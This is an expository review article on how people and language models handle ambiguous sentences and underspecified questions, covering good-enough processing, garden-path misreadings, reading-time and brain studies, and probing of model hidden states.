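# Do Language Models Process Ambiguous Input Shallowly and Fail to Notice It?

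## What does it mean to process ambiguity shallowly, and to notice it?

A sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one possible meaning, or reading. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope," for example, the man may have looked through a telescope, or the woman may have been carrying one. People constantly encounter ambiguous sentences and seldom pause over them. A reader might weigh both readings and pick one, pick one without noticing the other, or come away knowing only that there was a man, a woman and a telescope. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also respond to ambiguity in any of these ways, and their users often word questions loosely.

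Choosing one reading without saying so does harm when that reading is wrong. Suppose the writer meant that the woman had the telescope, but the reader thought the man had it. If asked who had the telescope, the reader will name the man and not mention that the sentence allowed another answer. Questions can be misread in the same way. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who types "When did the team win the championship?" without saying which team or which championship. A model that assumes the wrong team may still give the correct year for that team, so checking the year in a record book would not expose the mistake.

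An ambiguous input is a sentence or question that allows two or more plausible readings in its context. Whether an input is ambiguous therefore depends on the surrounding text and on what readers know. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares the telescope sentence with two similar ones. If "the dress" replaces "the telescope", the phrase can only describe the woman, because nobody looks through a dress. If the sentence ends "with his own eyes", the phrase can only describe how the man saw her. The grammar permits both structures in all three sentences, but readers rule one out in the last two because of what they know about dresses and eyes. In a story about a dress-shaped telescope, the dress sentence would be ambiguous again.

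### The kinds of ambiguity

Some ambiguities come from a single word. *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, by Poesio, gives the example "Kermit croaked", which can mean that Kermit made a noise or that he died. The ambiguity in the telescope sentence is structural. Every word keeps one meaning, but "with the telescope" can attach either to the seeing or to the woman.

Scope ambiguity involves quantifiers, words such as "every", "a" and "most" that indicate how many things a sentence is about. "Every kid climbed a tree", an example from *Parsers and Grammars* (Acuña-Fariña, 2022), can mean that each kid climbed some tree, perhaps a different one, or that they all climbed the same tree. Such readings are often hard to notice. Nobody takes "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to mean that the same person is in every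 accident, although the grammar allows it. Poesio holds that most sentences, perhaps all, are ambiguous in this purely grammatical way, and that it usually takes a linguist to find the extra readings. The definition above is limited to plausible readings because missing an implausible one is not a failure of understanding.

Ambiguity of reference arises when a pronoun or description could refer to more than one thing. Poesio worked on a computer system that planned rail freight in conversation with its user. If two engines had been mentioned and the user said "move the engine to Avon", he wanted the system to notice the ambiguity and ask which one the user meant, rather than make a sensible guess.

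Missing detail is different again, and strictly it is not ambiguity at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto announces a visit to one of them. The announcement has a single clear meaning and merely omits which sister. A question with such a gap is an underspecified question: it lacks a detail that a single answer requires. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort these gaps into types. "Who was the president?" needs a year. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" needs a country, and "Who played Annie?" needs a version of the film. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. (They label the war question a "scope" ambiguity, which has nothing to do with quantifiers.)

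Question-answering researchers commonly call all of these questions ambiguous. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a useful answer, since the remedy is the same. It matters more when interpreting the evidence, because a result about "ambiguous questions" may mostly concern questions that leave out a year or place, and may not apply to sentences like the telescope example.

Ambiguities also differ in how long they last. The telescope sentence is still ambiguous when it ends, but other sentences are ambiguous only for a few words. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most readers think the girl is feeding a lamb until they reach "was", which leaves only the reading in which somebody served her lamb. Psycholinguists use the term "garden-path sentence"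 for a sentence whose opening suggests a structure that a later word rules out.

The two cases call for different tests. A garden-path sentence has only one correct reading once it is complete, so a question about who fed whom can identify a reader who got it wrong. But a correct answer does not show that the reader noticed the ambiguity. As *The Effect of Ambiguity Awareness on Second Language Learners’ Prosodic Disambiguation* points out, someone who never detects the ambiguity and happens to choose the right structure has nothing to repair. Both readings of the telescope sentence are acceptable, so a test needs some measure other than accuracy to distinguish readers who noticed the ambiguity from those who did not.

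### Committing, keeping several readings, leaving the choice open

A reader may commit to one reading and revise it only if a later word clashes with it, or keep several readings and give each some weight. In the second case, "was" in the lamb sentence adds weight to a reading the reader already had. Psycholinguists have argued for decades over which account describes people better, as Timkey and colleagues recount. Jokes show that people can hold two readings at once when something prompts them to. Poesio cites "The first thing that strikes a stranger in New York is a big car", which is funny only to someone who has both senses of "strikes" in mind by the end.

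A reader might also build neither reading in full and keep an unresolved reading, which is a representation that leaves the choice open. For "Every kid climbed the tree", it might record the climbers, the climbing and a tree, but not which tree. Poesio argues for this option using sentences such as "A politician can fool most voters on most issues most of the time", followed by a second clause in the same style. If every ordering of the quantifiers counted as a reading, the whole sentence would have hundreds of thousands of readings. Grammar and logic eliminate many of them, but people understand the sentence with no apparent effort, and it is hard to believe that they list the remaining readings and choose one. Perhaps they never settle the order. Poesio adopts this as a hypothesis and works out its logic, but does not test it on readers.

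Leaving the choice open differs from taking the speaker to mean "one or the other". Poesio repeats the example "Does the butcher have kidneys?" The speaker meant one thing, and the listener has not yet worked out which. If the question meant "Does he sell kidneys or have them in his body?", the answer would always be yes.

None of these options amounts to noticing the ambiguity. Poesio counts an ambiguity as perceived when a listener arrives at more than one interpretation, yet he also cites evidence that people briefly activate several meanings of a word and let context filter them. A listener could do this for every ambiguous word in a conversation, such as "bank" or "bat", and remember no ambiguity. An unresolved reading is even weaker evidence of noticing, since a person may leave an ambiguity unresolved precisely because they never noticed it.

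### Inside a language model, and two senses of "shallow"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates each token's list using the tokens before it, so "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "savings". The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

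These probabilities are evidence of how a model reads a sentence, and we can measure them without asking it any questions. If a model gives "was" a fair chance after "The girl fed the lamb", it still allows for the reading in which the girl is the one eating.

"Shallow" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Psychologists call processing shallow when the reader does little analysis, for instance by never deciding what a phrase attaches to. *Task Sensitivity in L2 English Speakers’ Syntactic Processing* uses the word this way for readers whose task demands no definite interpretation. The idea belongs to the theory of good-enough processing, which holds that people analyse language only as far as their task requires. Acuña-Fariña compares this to driving, where people need a rough sense of the car in front but not its exact measurements.

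In machine learning, a shallow layer is one near the input. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a signal of ambiguity emerges in "shallow layers", meaning after few steps of computation. This does not show that the model processes the question shallowly in the psychologists' sense, because an ordinary language model runs every token through every layer, however easy or hard the sentence. Evidence of that kind of shallow processing has to come from what the model's hidden states or answers leave out.

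Hidden states can also show whether a model has settled on a meaning. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories after replacing pairs of words with invented ones. "Structalade" stood for the unrelated words "structure" and "marmelade", while "papango" covered mango and papaya much as "fruit" would. The hidden states for words like "structalade" reflected whichever meaning the context called for, while those for words like "papango" stayed general. This may be partly because mangoes and papayas appear in the same places in recipes, so the context gives little indication of which is meant. These were six-layer models trained on a narrow range of text, and large chatbots could behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to consider separately how models handle ambiguous words like "structalade"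 and missing details, as with "papango".

### Registering, reporting and acting

"Noticing" an ambiguity can mean registering it, reporting it or acting on it, and a person or a model may do one without the others. A person or model registers an ambiguity by having internal states that differ because the input is ambiguous, and reports it by saying that the input is ambiguous, whether or not anyone asked. Acting on it means asking a clarifying question, listing the readings or stating the one assumed. Chen and colleagues consider any of these three actions reasonable, but object to guessing a reading without saying so. Reporting and acting overlap, since a clarifying question usually reveals the ambiguity, but a model can also report without acting, as when it agrees that a question is ambiguous and, on another occasion, simply answers it.

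In people, the evidence that ambiguity registers comes from response times and brain activity. The listeners in *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* judged whether spoken sentences made sense. They took longer over sentences with ambiguous words, but with no detectable loss of accuracy, which was about 97% overall. *Roles of frontal and temporal regions in reinterpreting semantically ambiguous sentences* found more activity in frontal and temporal brain regions for ambiguous sentences, such as "the woman had to make the toast with a very old microphone", than for unambiguous ones.

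When a pronoun could refer to either of two people, electrodes on the scalp pick up a shift in voltage starting about 300 milliseconds later. *Marking the counterfactual* lists three possible explanations: the listener has merely noticed the ambiguity, is trying to resolve it, or is holding both readings in memory. The voltage shift alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

The nearest equivalent for a model is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from hidden states. Zhang and colleagues collected hidden states while models processed ambiguous and clear questions, trained a probe to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on new questions. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information that correlates with ambiguity. The probe could be detecting ambiguity itself or just the absence of a date or a place name, and only the former would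 count as registering ambiguity. Its success also does not show that the model uses the information. To investigate that, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector (another list of numbers) to the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues used steering to push models from answering an ambiguous question towards declining to answer or asking for more information. This shows that changing the hidden states can alter the response, but not whether the model relies on the same states without steering.

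People's reports of whether they noticed an ambiguity are also imperfect evidence. In *Judging the veracity of ambiguous sentences*, eighty people judged whether sentences they heard were true of pictures they saw. The first five sentences were unambiguous and the sixth was ambiguous. Those who said they had seen the ambiguity before responding had taken longer to respond than those who said they had not. This gives their claims some support, although slower people may also have had more time to notice. People saw the ambiguity most often when both readings were true of the picture, so noticing depended on the situation as well as on the sentence.

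The obvious way to test whether a model notices ambiguity is to ask it whether a sentence is ambiguous, but the question itself suggests that the sentence may be. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that Gemma, one of their four models, said yes to almost everything, so a yes from it is no evidence that it noticed an ambiguity. A model might also handle an ambiguous sentence sensibly but answer wrongly when asked about it. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) cautions that asking a model for a judgement about language often gives different results from testing it on language in ordinary use. An unprompted report of ambiguity is better evidence, if a model ever produces one.

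A user can see whether someone asks about an ambiguity, but someone who does not ask may still have noticed it. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) gives good reason to think so. It examines 100 dialogues in which one person, the architect, told another, the builder, how to assemble a structure in the video game Minecraft. The dialogues contained plenty of ambiguous references, and the builders asked many questions, but almost never about those references. The paper found only one case that came close, in which the architect referred to "the previous one", which could have meant either of two things. The builder went ahead, got it wrong, corrected the work and asked "like that?" A language model given the same conversation immediately asked which of the two the architect meant.

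We can't tell from the transcript whether the builder missed the ambiguity or noticed it and decided that placing a wrong block was less trouble than asking a question. It is just as hard to tell why a model doesn't ask for clarification. Su and Cardie suspect that training plays a part, because people who rate a model's responses tend to reward direct answers, and a model trained on those ratings would learn to give them even to questions that it labels ambiguous when asked. They did not test that explanation. If it is right, the number of clarifying questions a model asks mostly reflects what training rewarded and is weak evidence of whether the model noticed the ambiguity.

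## Do people leave ambiguities unresolved?

The theory of good-enough processing predicts that people will often leave an ambiguity unresolved. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro proposed it in 2002, when most theories assumed that readers build a single, complete structure for each sentence. Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, illustrate the idea with "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars." Singers have little use for binoculars, so a reader who drew on everything they knew would conclude that the audience member has them. In conversation, though, it may not matter who has them, and the listener soon has to process the next sentence.

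The theory makes three claims: people leave ambiguities unresolved, they rely on rules of thumb (heuristics) instead of a full grammatical analysis, and they analyse a sentence deeply only if the task requires it. The best-supported rule of thumb is that the first noun names whoever performs the action. Ferreira and Patson report that when college students heard sentences such as "the dog was bitten by the man" and had to say who did the biting, a large proportion got it wrong. Those students had settled on a reading, as have people who hold on to their first reading of a garden-path sentence. Leaving an ambiguity unresolved means not settling on any reading, which is harder to demonstrate.

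Some ambiguities seem easy to leave open. "Mary and John saved $100" could mean $100 each or $100 together, and Ferreira and Patson cite evidence that readers commit to neither until the text requires it. "Convent" can mean a building or an institution, and readers have little trouble with whichever meaning they need. A vague understanding is enough in both cases. It is more surprising if people stay vague about which of two characters did something embarrassing.

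### Why ambiguous sentences can be quicker to read

In "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated," either woman could have scratched herself. If a son replaces the maid, the pronoun shows who is meant: "himself" refers to the son and "herself" to the princess. Several influential models predicted that the ambiguous maid sentence would take longest to read, because in these models the possible interpretations compete, and choosing between them takes longer when they are evenly matched.

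In *Adjunct attachment is not a form of lexical ambiguity resolution*, Traxler, Pickering and Clifton (1998) tested the prediction by tracking readers' eye movements in three experiments. One used the gender of a pronoun to rule out a reading, and the other two used plausibility. In "The son of the driver that had the moustache was pretty cool", either man could have the moustache, whereas in "The driver of the car that had the moustache" only the driver could. People read "moustache" faster when it fitted both nouns, an effect psycholinguists call the ambiguity advantage.

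Other experiments also found that people read ambiguous sentences more easily. *Reanalysis in sentence processing* used sentences built like the telescope example. Readers had less difficulty with "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with the rifle", where either man could have the rifle, than with a version where the poacher was replaced by a leopard, which could not have it. In *Evidence against competition during syntactic ambiguity resolution*, Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues returned to phrases that could describe either of two nouns. In one of their experiments, readers spent 1,339 milliseconds on the critical words of ambiguous sentences, compared with 1,458 or 1,500 milliseconds when the meaning allowed only one noun, as in "the province of the governor retiring after the troubles", where only the governor could be retiring.

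These results do not rule out every model in which interpretations compete. In *Absence of real evidence against competition during syntactic ambiguity resolution*, Green and Mitchell used simulations to argue that critics had misdescribed what the main competition model predicts, and that the reading data are compatible with the model. Their argument works best when readers strongly prefer one interpretation from the start, but that preference is weak for sentences like the one about the maid.

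On the good-enough account, people read the maid sentence quickly because they skip the decision. Van Gompel and colleagues objected that readers would have to analyse every sentence anyway to know when they can skip it, because nobody can tell that a reading is impossible without first working it out. Swets, Desmet and Clifton (2008), in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, reply that a rough check is enough. On reaching "herself", the reader compares its gender with the two nouns. If one noun clashes, the reader has to attach the phrase to the other, which takes time. If neither clashes, the reader moves on without choosing.

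### What happens when readers expect to be asked

If people leave an ambiguity unresolved because they don't need to resolve it, they should resolve it when they do need to. Swets and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had never asked who the ambiguous phrase described, so readers had no reason to work it out. They divided 144 students into three groups of 48. Everyone read the same kinds of sentences one word at a time, pressing a button to see the next word. After every test sentence, one group answered a question about the ambiguous phrase, such as "Did the princess scratch in public?", and another answered an easy question, such as "Was anyone humiliated?" The third group got easy questions only occasionally.

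The students who expected questions about the scratching read more carefully, spending an average of 586 milliseconds on the pronoun, compared with 449 and 472 in the other groups. Reading times for the next words, "in public", were more telling. Students who expected easy questions read those words fastest in the ambiguous sentences, as Traxler and colleagues would have predicted. Students who expected questions about the scratching showed no such ambiguity advantage. They read the words no faster in the ambiguous sentences than in the sentences about the princess, and slowed down only when the pronoun referred to the son.

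The result is less clear than this summary suggests. Among students who got easy questions, the speed advantage of the ambiguous sentences over the princess sentences was statistically reliable across sentences but not across readers. The students who answered questions about the scratching also got harder questions about the filler sentences, so they may have read everything more carefully. Still, extra care alone would slow their reading of all the sentences, and would not obviously remove the ambiguous sentences' advantage.

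The other main evidence was how long students took to answer. Logačev and Vasishth (2016), in *Understanding underspecification*, reanalysed the data from the students who answered questions about the scratching. They left out the 11 of 48 students who got at least half the questions wrong for one of the unambiguous sentence types. The averages for the other 37 were as follows.

| Sentence | Reading "himself/herself in public" | Answering the question | Answers favouring the princess |
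|---|---|---|---|
| maid of the princess … herself | 1,958 ms | 3,033 ms | 59% |
| son of the princess … himself | 2,143 ms | 2,826 ms | 22% |
| son of the princess … herself | 1,845 ms | 2,512 ms | 83% |

Students took longest to answer questions about the scratching when the sentence was ambiguous. Easy questions took no longer after ambiguous sentences than after clear ones, so the delay was specific to questions about the scratching. Swets and colleagues infer that students sometimes left the phrase unattached while reading, even though they knew a question was coming, and had to attach it when the question appeared.

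### The race between readings

Readers could read an ambiguous sentence quickly and still choose an interpretation. Logačev (2014) sets out the main rival explanation, the unrestricted race model, in *Underspecification and Parallel Processing in Sentence Comprehension*. In this model, readers start building both structures when they reach "who" and adopt whichever they finish first. The time each structure takes depends partly on its complexity and plausibility and partly on chance, so readers sometimes attach the clause to the maid and sometimes to the princess.

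Suppose half of readers first take the princess to be the one who scratched, and half take the other noun. In "The son of the princess who scratched himself", readers who picked the princess must revise when they reach "himself". If the last word is "herself" instead, readers who picked the son must revise. Nobody has to revise in "The maid of the princess who scratched herself", because "herself" fits both nouns. That sentence therefore has the shortest average reading time, even though every reader has chosen one reading and may never have noticed the other.

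A race between two structures can save time even without revision. If the structures take times T₁ and T₂, a reader who accepts either one waits only for the faster, min(T₁, T₂). Suppose each structure takes either 400 or 600 milliseconds, with equal probability and independently of the other. A reader whose sentence allows only one structure waits 500 milliseconds on average. A reader who accepts either structure waits 600 milliseconds only when both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average wait is 450 milliseconds. The saving is greatest when the two structures take about equally long.

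Logačev and Vasishth mention another explanation, from Levy, based on surprisal. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it, and people tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. Suppose a reader thinks the two people mentioned are equally likely to be the one scratching, and is sure that the next word will be "himself" or "herself". After "the maid of the princess who scratched", "herself" is certain, so its surprisal is zero. After "the son of the princess who scratched", "herself" has a probability of one half, so its surprisal is one bit. This reader finds the first sentence, which is ambiguous, easier even while considering both readings.

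So readers can show the same ambiguity advantage whether they have chosen one interpretation, are weighing both or have settled nothing.

Swets and colleagues argue that their other results are evidence against the race model. The existing model did not account for the questions readers expected. It could explain why students who expected questions about the scratching read the maid and princess sentences equally fast only if the princess won every time. But students who expected easy questions were slowed equally by "himself" and "herself", so the princess did not always win. And if everyone had chosen an interpretation while reading, questions about ambiguous sentences should not have taken longer to answer. A defender of the model could say that people who keep getting questions about the same ambiguity start looking for the other interpretation once the question appears. Swets and colleagues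 call this reasonable but see no independent reason to believe it.

### How often do readers leave the choice open?

Logačev and Vasishth noticed that the theory made a more specific prediction than anyone had tested, which was that whenever a student leaves the phrase unattached, that same student should read the sentence quickly and then answer slowly. An average over all the students can't show whether fast reading and slow answers occur together, so the researchers built statistical models in which students left the phrase unattached in only some readings of the ambiguous sentences, and estimated how many.

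In one model, called partial specification, the reader remembers that the maid and the princess are both candidates and picks one when the question comes. In the other, non-specification, the reader stores nothing about the candidates and has to guess. The partial-specification model estimated that 7% of ambiguous sentences were left unresolved (95% interval 0 to 17%), and the non-specification model estimated 6% (1 to 12%). A model in which students never left the choice open did slightly better than either on a score that rewards fit and penalises flexibility, but the margin was too small to be decisive. The first two models could explain the slow answers only if many sentences were left unresolved, but then their predicted reading times would be too short.

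This considerably weakens the argument from slow answers. It provides much less evidence about casual reading, because the data come only from students who knew they would have to say who did the scratching and so had the best reason to decide. The students who expected easy questions might have left the choice open far more often, but nobody asked them about the scratching, so their data cannot show whether they did.

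The models support the idea that people take shortcuts, even in the careful group. In the best-fitting model, students chose a noun without using the grammar in about 28% of the unambiguous sentences, and on about 23% of all questions they guessed because they couldn't recall what they had read. However, a student who picks the wrong noun has still resolved the ambiguity.

Logačev's own experiments fully supported neither of the original theories. In Turkish, where a relative clause comes before the nouns it could describe, he found no ambiguity advantage, although he would expect one if readers were skipping the decision. A German experiment also favoured the race model, but another showed that the task affects how people treat an ambiguity, which the model had not allowed for. He therefore proposed that readers can change when they stop, so an ambiguity can speed them up or slow them down.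 They accept the first reading to finish if any reading will do, but wait for the slower one if the task requires both. In the example above, waiting for both would take 550 milliseconds on average, longer than either reading takes alone.

### Other kinds of ambiguity

Experiments with pronouns have found both effects. In *The processing of ambiguous pronominal reference is sensitive to depth of processing*, 156 Dutch speakers read sentences such as "Abel lent Gijs the book before he went on holiday", in which "he" could be either man. Some had to answer questions such as "Who went on holiday?", and they read the ambiguous sentences more slowly than versions with a man and a woman. Others had to say only who lent the book, and ambiguity made no reliable difference to their reading times. Under both good-enough processing and the race account, this second group should have read the ambiguous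 sentences faster. Grant and colleagues did find such an advantage in 2020, when they tracked the eyes of people reading English sentences with ambiguous pronouns.

"Every kid climbed a tree" is ambiguous even though its words and syntax are not, as Dwivedi and Goldhawk observe in *Semantic Underspecification and Anaphora* (2009). Dwivedi's *Interpreting quantifier scope ambiguity* (2013) followed sentences like "Every boy climbed a tree", which most people take to involve several trees, with either "The trees were in the park" or "The tree was in the park". Readers who had settled on several trees should slow down at the single tree. They did so only when they had to answer questions such as "How many trees were climbed?" But these readers also slowed down there when the first sentence was unambiguous, so they may simply have expected several boys to need several trees. This weakens what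 otherwise looks like good evidence that the task determines whether people resolve the ambiguity.

Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between sentence comprehension and lexical-semantic retuning*, tested whether the way people understand an ambiguous word in a sentence affects how they interpret it later. In one version of a sentence, an old man has a long way to swim before the word "bank" appears, so it is already clear that the bank is a riverbank. In the other version, "bank" comes before the mention of swimming. Later, people heard "bank" on its own and gave the first related word that came to mind. If they had understood it as a riverbank, they should be more likely to think of rivers. This effect appeared reliably when the clue had come before "bank". When the clue came afterwards, the effect appeared only if the original task had made people think harder about the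 sentence by asking whether another word was related to it.

People therefore do not always go back and work out a word's meaning when a later clue allows them to. But the missing trace does not show that they left the meaning open, because they may have taken the word to mean a place that keeps money, its more common meaning, and never corrected it.

### Why the evidence is mixed

By November 2022, 531 works in the Scopus database had cited the 2002 paper by Ferreira and her colleagues, but most mention it in passing or use it afterwards to explain an unexpected result, rather than testing it. To find the tests, one can keep only experiments that discuss the paper both in the introduction and when interpreting the results. This leaves 81, of which 21 test at least one of the three claims on healthy adults. The filter is crude because it misses any test that does not cite the paper, including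 earlier work by Traxler and colleagues.

The results of those 21 studies conflict. In a Spanish experiment by von der Malsburg and Vasishth, readers with poorer working memory showed a larger ambiguity advantage, as expected if leaving a choice open saves effort. But Bader and Meng found that German listeners could correctly judge whether a sentence was plausible and still misname who had done what to whom. They must have worked out who did what to judge the plausibility, so they probably made the mistake when recalling the sentence. A wrong answer to a comprehension question may therefore come from poor memory rather than shallow reading.

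Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an unresolved ambiguity. Several of the studies use garden-path sentences, which have only one possible structure by the time they end, so misunderstanding one is different from leaving the maid sentence unresolved. The theory also does not specify in advance which tasks call for deep processing. If readers analyse a sentence thoroughly, the theory's supporters can always say that the task must have required it, so no result could count against them. The experiment by Swets and colleagues is valuable partly because it avoids this problem. Readers clearly have to choose an interpretation to answer who scratched herself, but not to answer whether anyone was humiliated.

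Laboratory experiments may also make people look more thorough than they usually are. Ferreira and Patson point out that people who read sentences in an experiment may assume they are supposed to work out exactly what each one means. They have less reason to do so with a message from a friend.

### Did the readers notice?

Participants in these reading experiments didn't have to say whether a sentence was ambiguous, and their reading times don't show whether they noticed. Someone who read the maid sentence quickly may have pictured the princess scratching and never thought of the maid. If Swets and colleagues are right about the quick gender check, the reader did find that "herself" suited both women. The reader then had the information needed to notice the ambiguity, but may have moved on without noticing it.

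Slow reading is a more promising sign that people have noticed an ambiguity. In the picture experiment described earlier, the people who reported seeing the ambiguity were also slower. The Dutch readers who slowed down at an ambiguous "he" may also have noticed it, but they may just have found it hard to decide who was meant. The slow answers about the maid and the princess are open to a similar doubt, since the question itself could have made the students realise that the sentence did not say who was scratching. They could press only "yes" or "no", so a student who had spotted both readings could not report it.

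## Do people notice when they have misread a sentence?

"While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" can only mean that Anna dressed herself while the baby played. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* explains that readers tend to take "the baby" as the object of "dressed" at first and run into trouble at "played", which then has no subject. To repair the sentence fully, they must make the baby the subject of "played" and also stop treating it as the one Anna dressed. They have to make the first change because "played" needs a subject, but nothing later in the sentence forces them to go back and change what Anna was doing.

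Researchers can compare a reader's answer about Anna with the reader's eye movements and brain activity at "played". If someone misreads the sentence, those measurements help show whether they missed the problem or registered it and misread the sentence anyway.

### Keeping the wrong reading along with the right one

Psycholinguists long measured how much such sentences slowed readers down and assumed that readers got the meaning right in the end. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) tested that assumption in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* by asking readers what they had understood. In one experiment, 24 students read sentences such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor." They answered correctly 88% of the time when asked whether the steak fell, but wrongly said yes 62% of the time when asked whether Harry chewed the steak. Each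 student answered only one of the two questions about any given sentence. But if both rates held for the same readers and sentences, then at least 50% of the time (88 + 62 − 100) a reader must have believed both that the steak fell and that Harry chewed it.

The 62% figure overstates how often students misread the sentence, because it is reasonable to guess that a man who is chewing when a steak falls was chewing the steak. Students said yes 49% of the time even when the sentence began with the falling steak and ended "as Harry chewed", an order that doesn't cause the misreading. Still, the initial misreading added to the errors, and it added more when it lasted longer. In "the steak that was brown and juicy", the noun comes early, so readers think Harry is chewing the steak for several words before they reach "fell". This wording raised wrong answers from 51% to 73%, but it made almost no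 difference when the sentence began with the steak.

Readers have much less reason to make this guess with verbs like "dress", because "Anna dressed" with no object means that she dressed herself. Sixteen other students read sentences with these verbs, some with a comma after the verb to prevent the misreading. They wrongly said that Anna dressed the baby 57% of the time without the comma and 12% with it.

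The question "Did Anna dress the baby?" could itself have reminded readers of the misreading. In *Lingering Misinterpretations in Garden-Path Sentences*, Patson, Darowski and colleagues (2009) therefore had fifty students read each sentence and, after it disappeared, type its meaning in their own words. "Anna bathed the baby and it spit up on the bed" counted as keeping both readings. "The baby spit up on the bed while Anna took a bath" counted as fully correcting the misreading. Overall, 72% of the paraphrases kept both readings when the sentence had no comma, compared with 29% when it had one. The results for the two kinds of verb were as follows.

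| Measure | Verb | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "yes" answers (Christianson and colleagues) | like "dress" | 57% | 12% |
| | like "hunt" | 72% | 42% |
| Paraphrases keeping both readings (Patson and colleagues) | like "dress" | 74% | 19% |
| | like "hunt" | 69% | 38% |

No more than 5% of the paraphrases in any condition gave only the misreading, that Anna bathed the baby. Nearly everyone understood that the baby spat up, and most also still believed that Anna was bathing it. The mistake may be so easy to miss because a woman bathing a baby that spits up is an ordinary scene, and it conflicts only with the grammar of a sentence that the reader can no longer see.

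Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, point to recent evidence that people sometimes fail to form any coherent interpretation of the harder garden-path sentences.

### What happens at the moment of conflict

People might keep the wrong reading because they never finish building the right structure. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* by tracking the eye movements of 24 students. The students read sentences with openings such as "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself". Grammatically, "himself" must refer to David's father, the subject of "gave". Another version had "David's mother", which doesn't match the gender of "himself". The mismatch should disturb only readers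 who have correctly made the mother the subject of "grew" and "gave".

Readers registered the problem at "grew". In the version with the father, they took an average of 592 milliseconds from first reaching that word to moving past it, including any rereading. A comma after "telephoned", which prevents the misreading, reduced this to 350 milliseconds. The clash between "himself" and "mother" slowed them by 120 milliseconds in the garden-path sentences and 118 in the sentences with a comma, so they had built the right structure in both by the time they reached "himself".

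The wrong reading still persisted. In a second experiment, 28 adults read a sentence that began "While Frank dried off the truck" and continued with a stray dog peeing on the truck. In the next sentence, Frank finished drying himself off. Readers' first pass over "himself off" took 341 milliseconds, compared with 301 when the earlier sentence contained a comma. This delay did not occur when "the grass" replaced "the truck", since drying off grass makes little sense. Slattery and colleagues conclude that readers build the correct structure without fully discarding the wrong one. The delay was short and was not reliable in measures that included rereading, so it is weaker evidence than the slowdown at "grew".

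The questions in the first experiment were not about the misreading, so they cannot show whether the people who slowed down at "grew" also understood the sentence. Qian and Garnsey (2015), in *Why Do Readers Answer Questions Incorrectly After Reading Garden-path Sentences?*, compared reading times before right and wrong answers. If people answer wrongly because they skip the repair, the signs of repair should be weaker on the sentences they get wrong. Thirty-two students read sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", but with a longer description of the deer. Reading times at "ran into" averaged 455 milliseconds before right answers and 445 before wrong ones, a difference too small to be reliable.

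They then recorded the brain activity of other students and analysed the data from 48 of them. They measured the P600, a positive shift in voltage that starts about 600 milliseconds after a word and is associated with revising a sentence's structure. "Ran" produced a larger P600 when the sentence had no comma, as it should if readers were revising. But the P600 was no larger when the student later answered correctly. Qian, Garnsey and Christianson (2018) report the same pattern in *A comparison of online and offline measures of good-enough processing*. They also found no difference in reading times between correct and incorrect answers when they asked whether the sentence had explicitly said that the man hunted the deer.

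Qian and Garnsey had 26 people rate how likely it was that the man hunted the deer, and the students in the main experiments gave more wrong answers when the event was likelier. Those students wrongly said yes to 46% of the questions even when the sentence had a comma, so many of their errors were probably guesses about the hunt. These guesses could make it hard to detect a real difference in the brain recordings between people who repaired the sentence and people who did not. Still, if most wrong answers had come from readers who passed "ran" without trouble, the P600 should have been smaller before those answers, and there was no sign that it was.

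### Mistakes made while answering

A reader who builds the right structure but answers wrongly may be making the mistake while answering. The best evidence for this comes from passive sentences such as "the dog was bitten by the man", which are not garden paths. In Ferreira's 2003 experiment, some students who heard such sentences took the dog for the biter. Ferreira and Patson note that the sentences were clear and that the students were under little time pressure. The students had no trouble with "it was the man who bit the dog", although this construction is much rarer. That fits the rule of thumb that the first noun names the one who acts, since the biter comes first.

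People may apply that rule only when they answer. This would explain why the listeners in Bader and Meng's 2018 study could judge a sentence's plausibility correctly and still misname who did what. To name the biter, a listener has to remember the sentence and match the question to one of its two nouns. A listener who understood the sentence but has begun to forget it may say the dog, because it was mentioned first and because dogs bite.

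Riven (2017), in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect*, investigated the similar idea that comprehension is sound and only people's judgements about language are "good enough". The source of these errors is still unsettled, and Bader and Meng (2021), in *Processing noncanonical sentences*, list it as one of the two main questions about sentences with unusual word order. Some errors also seem to arise earlier. In some recordings of brain activity, implausible sentences that people later misread produced no more response than plausible ones, which suggests that people had not registered anything odd.

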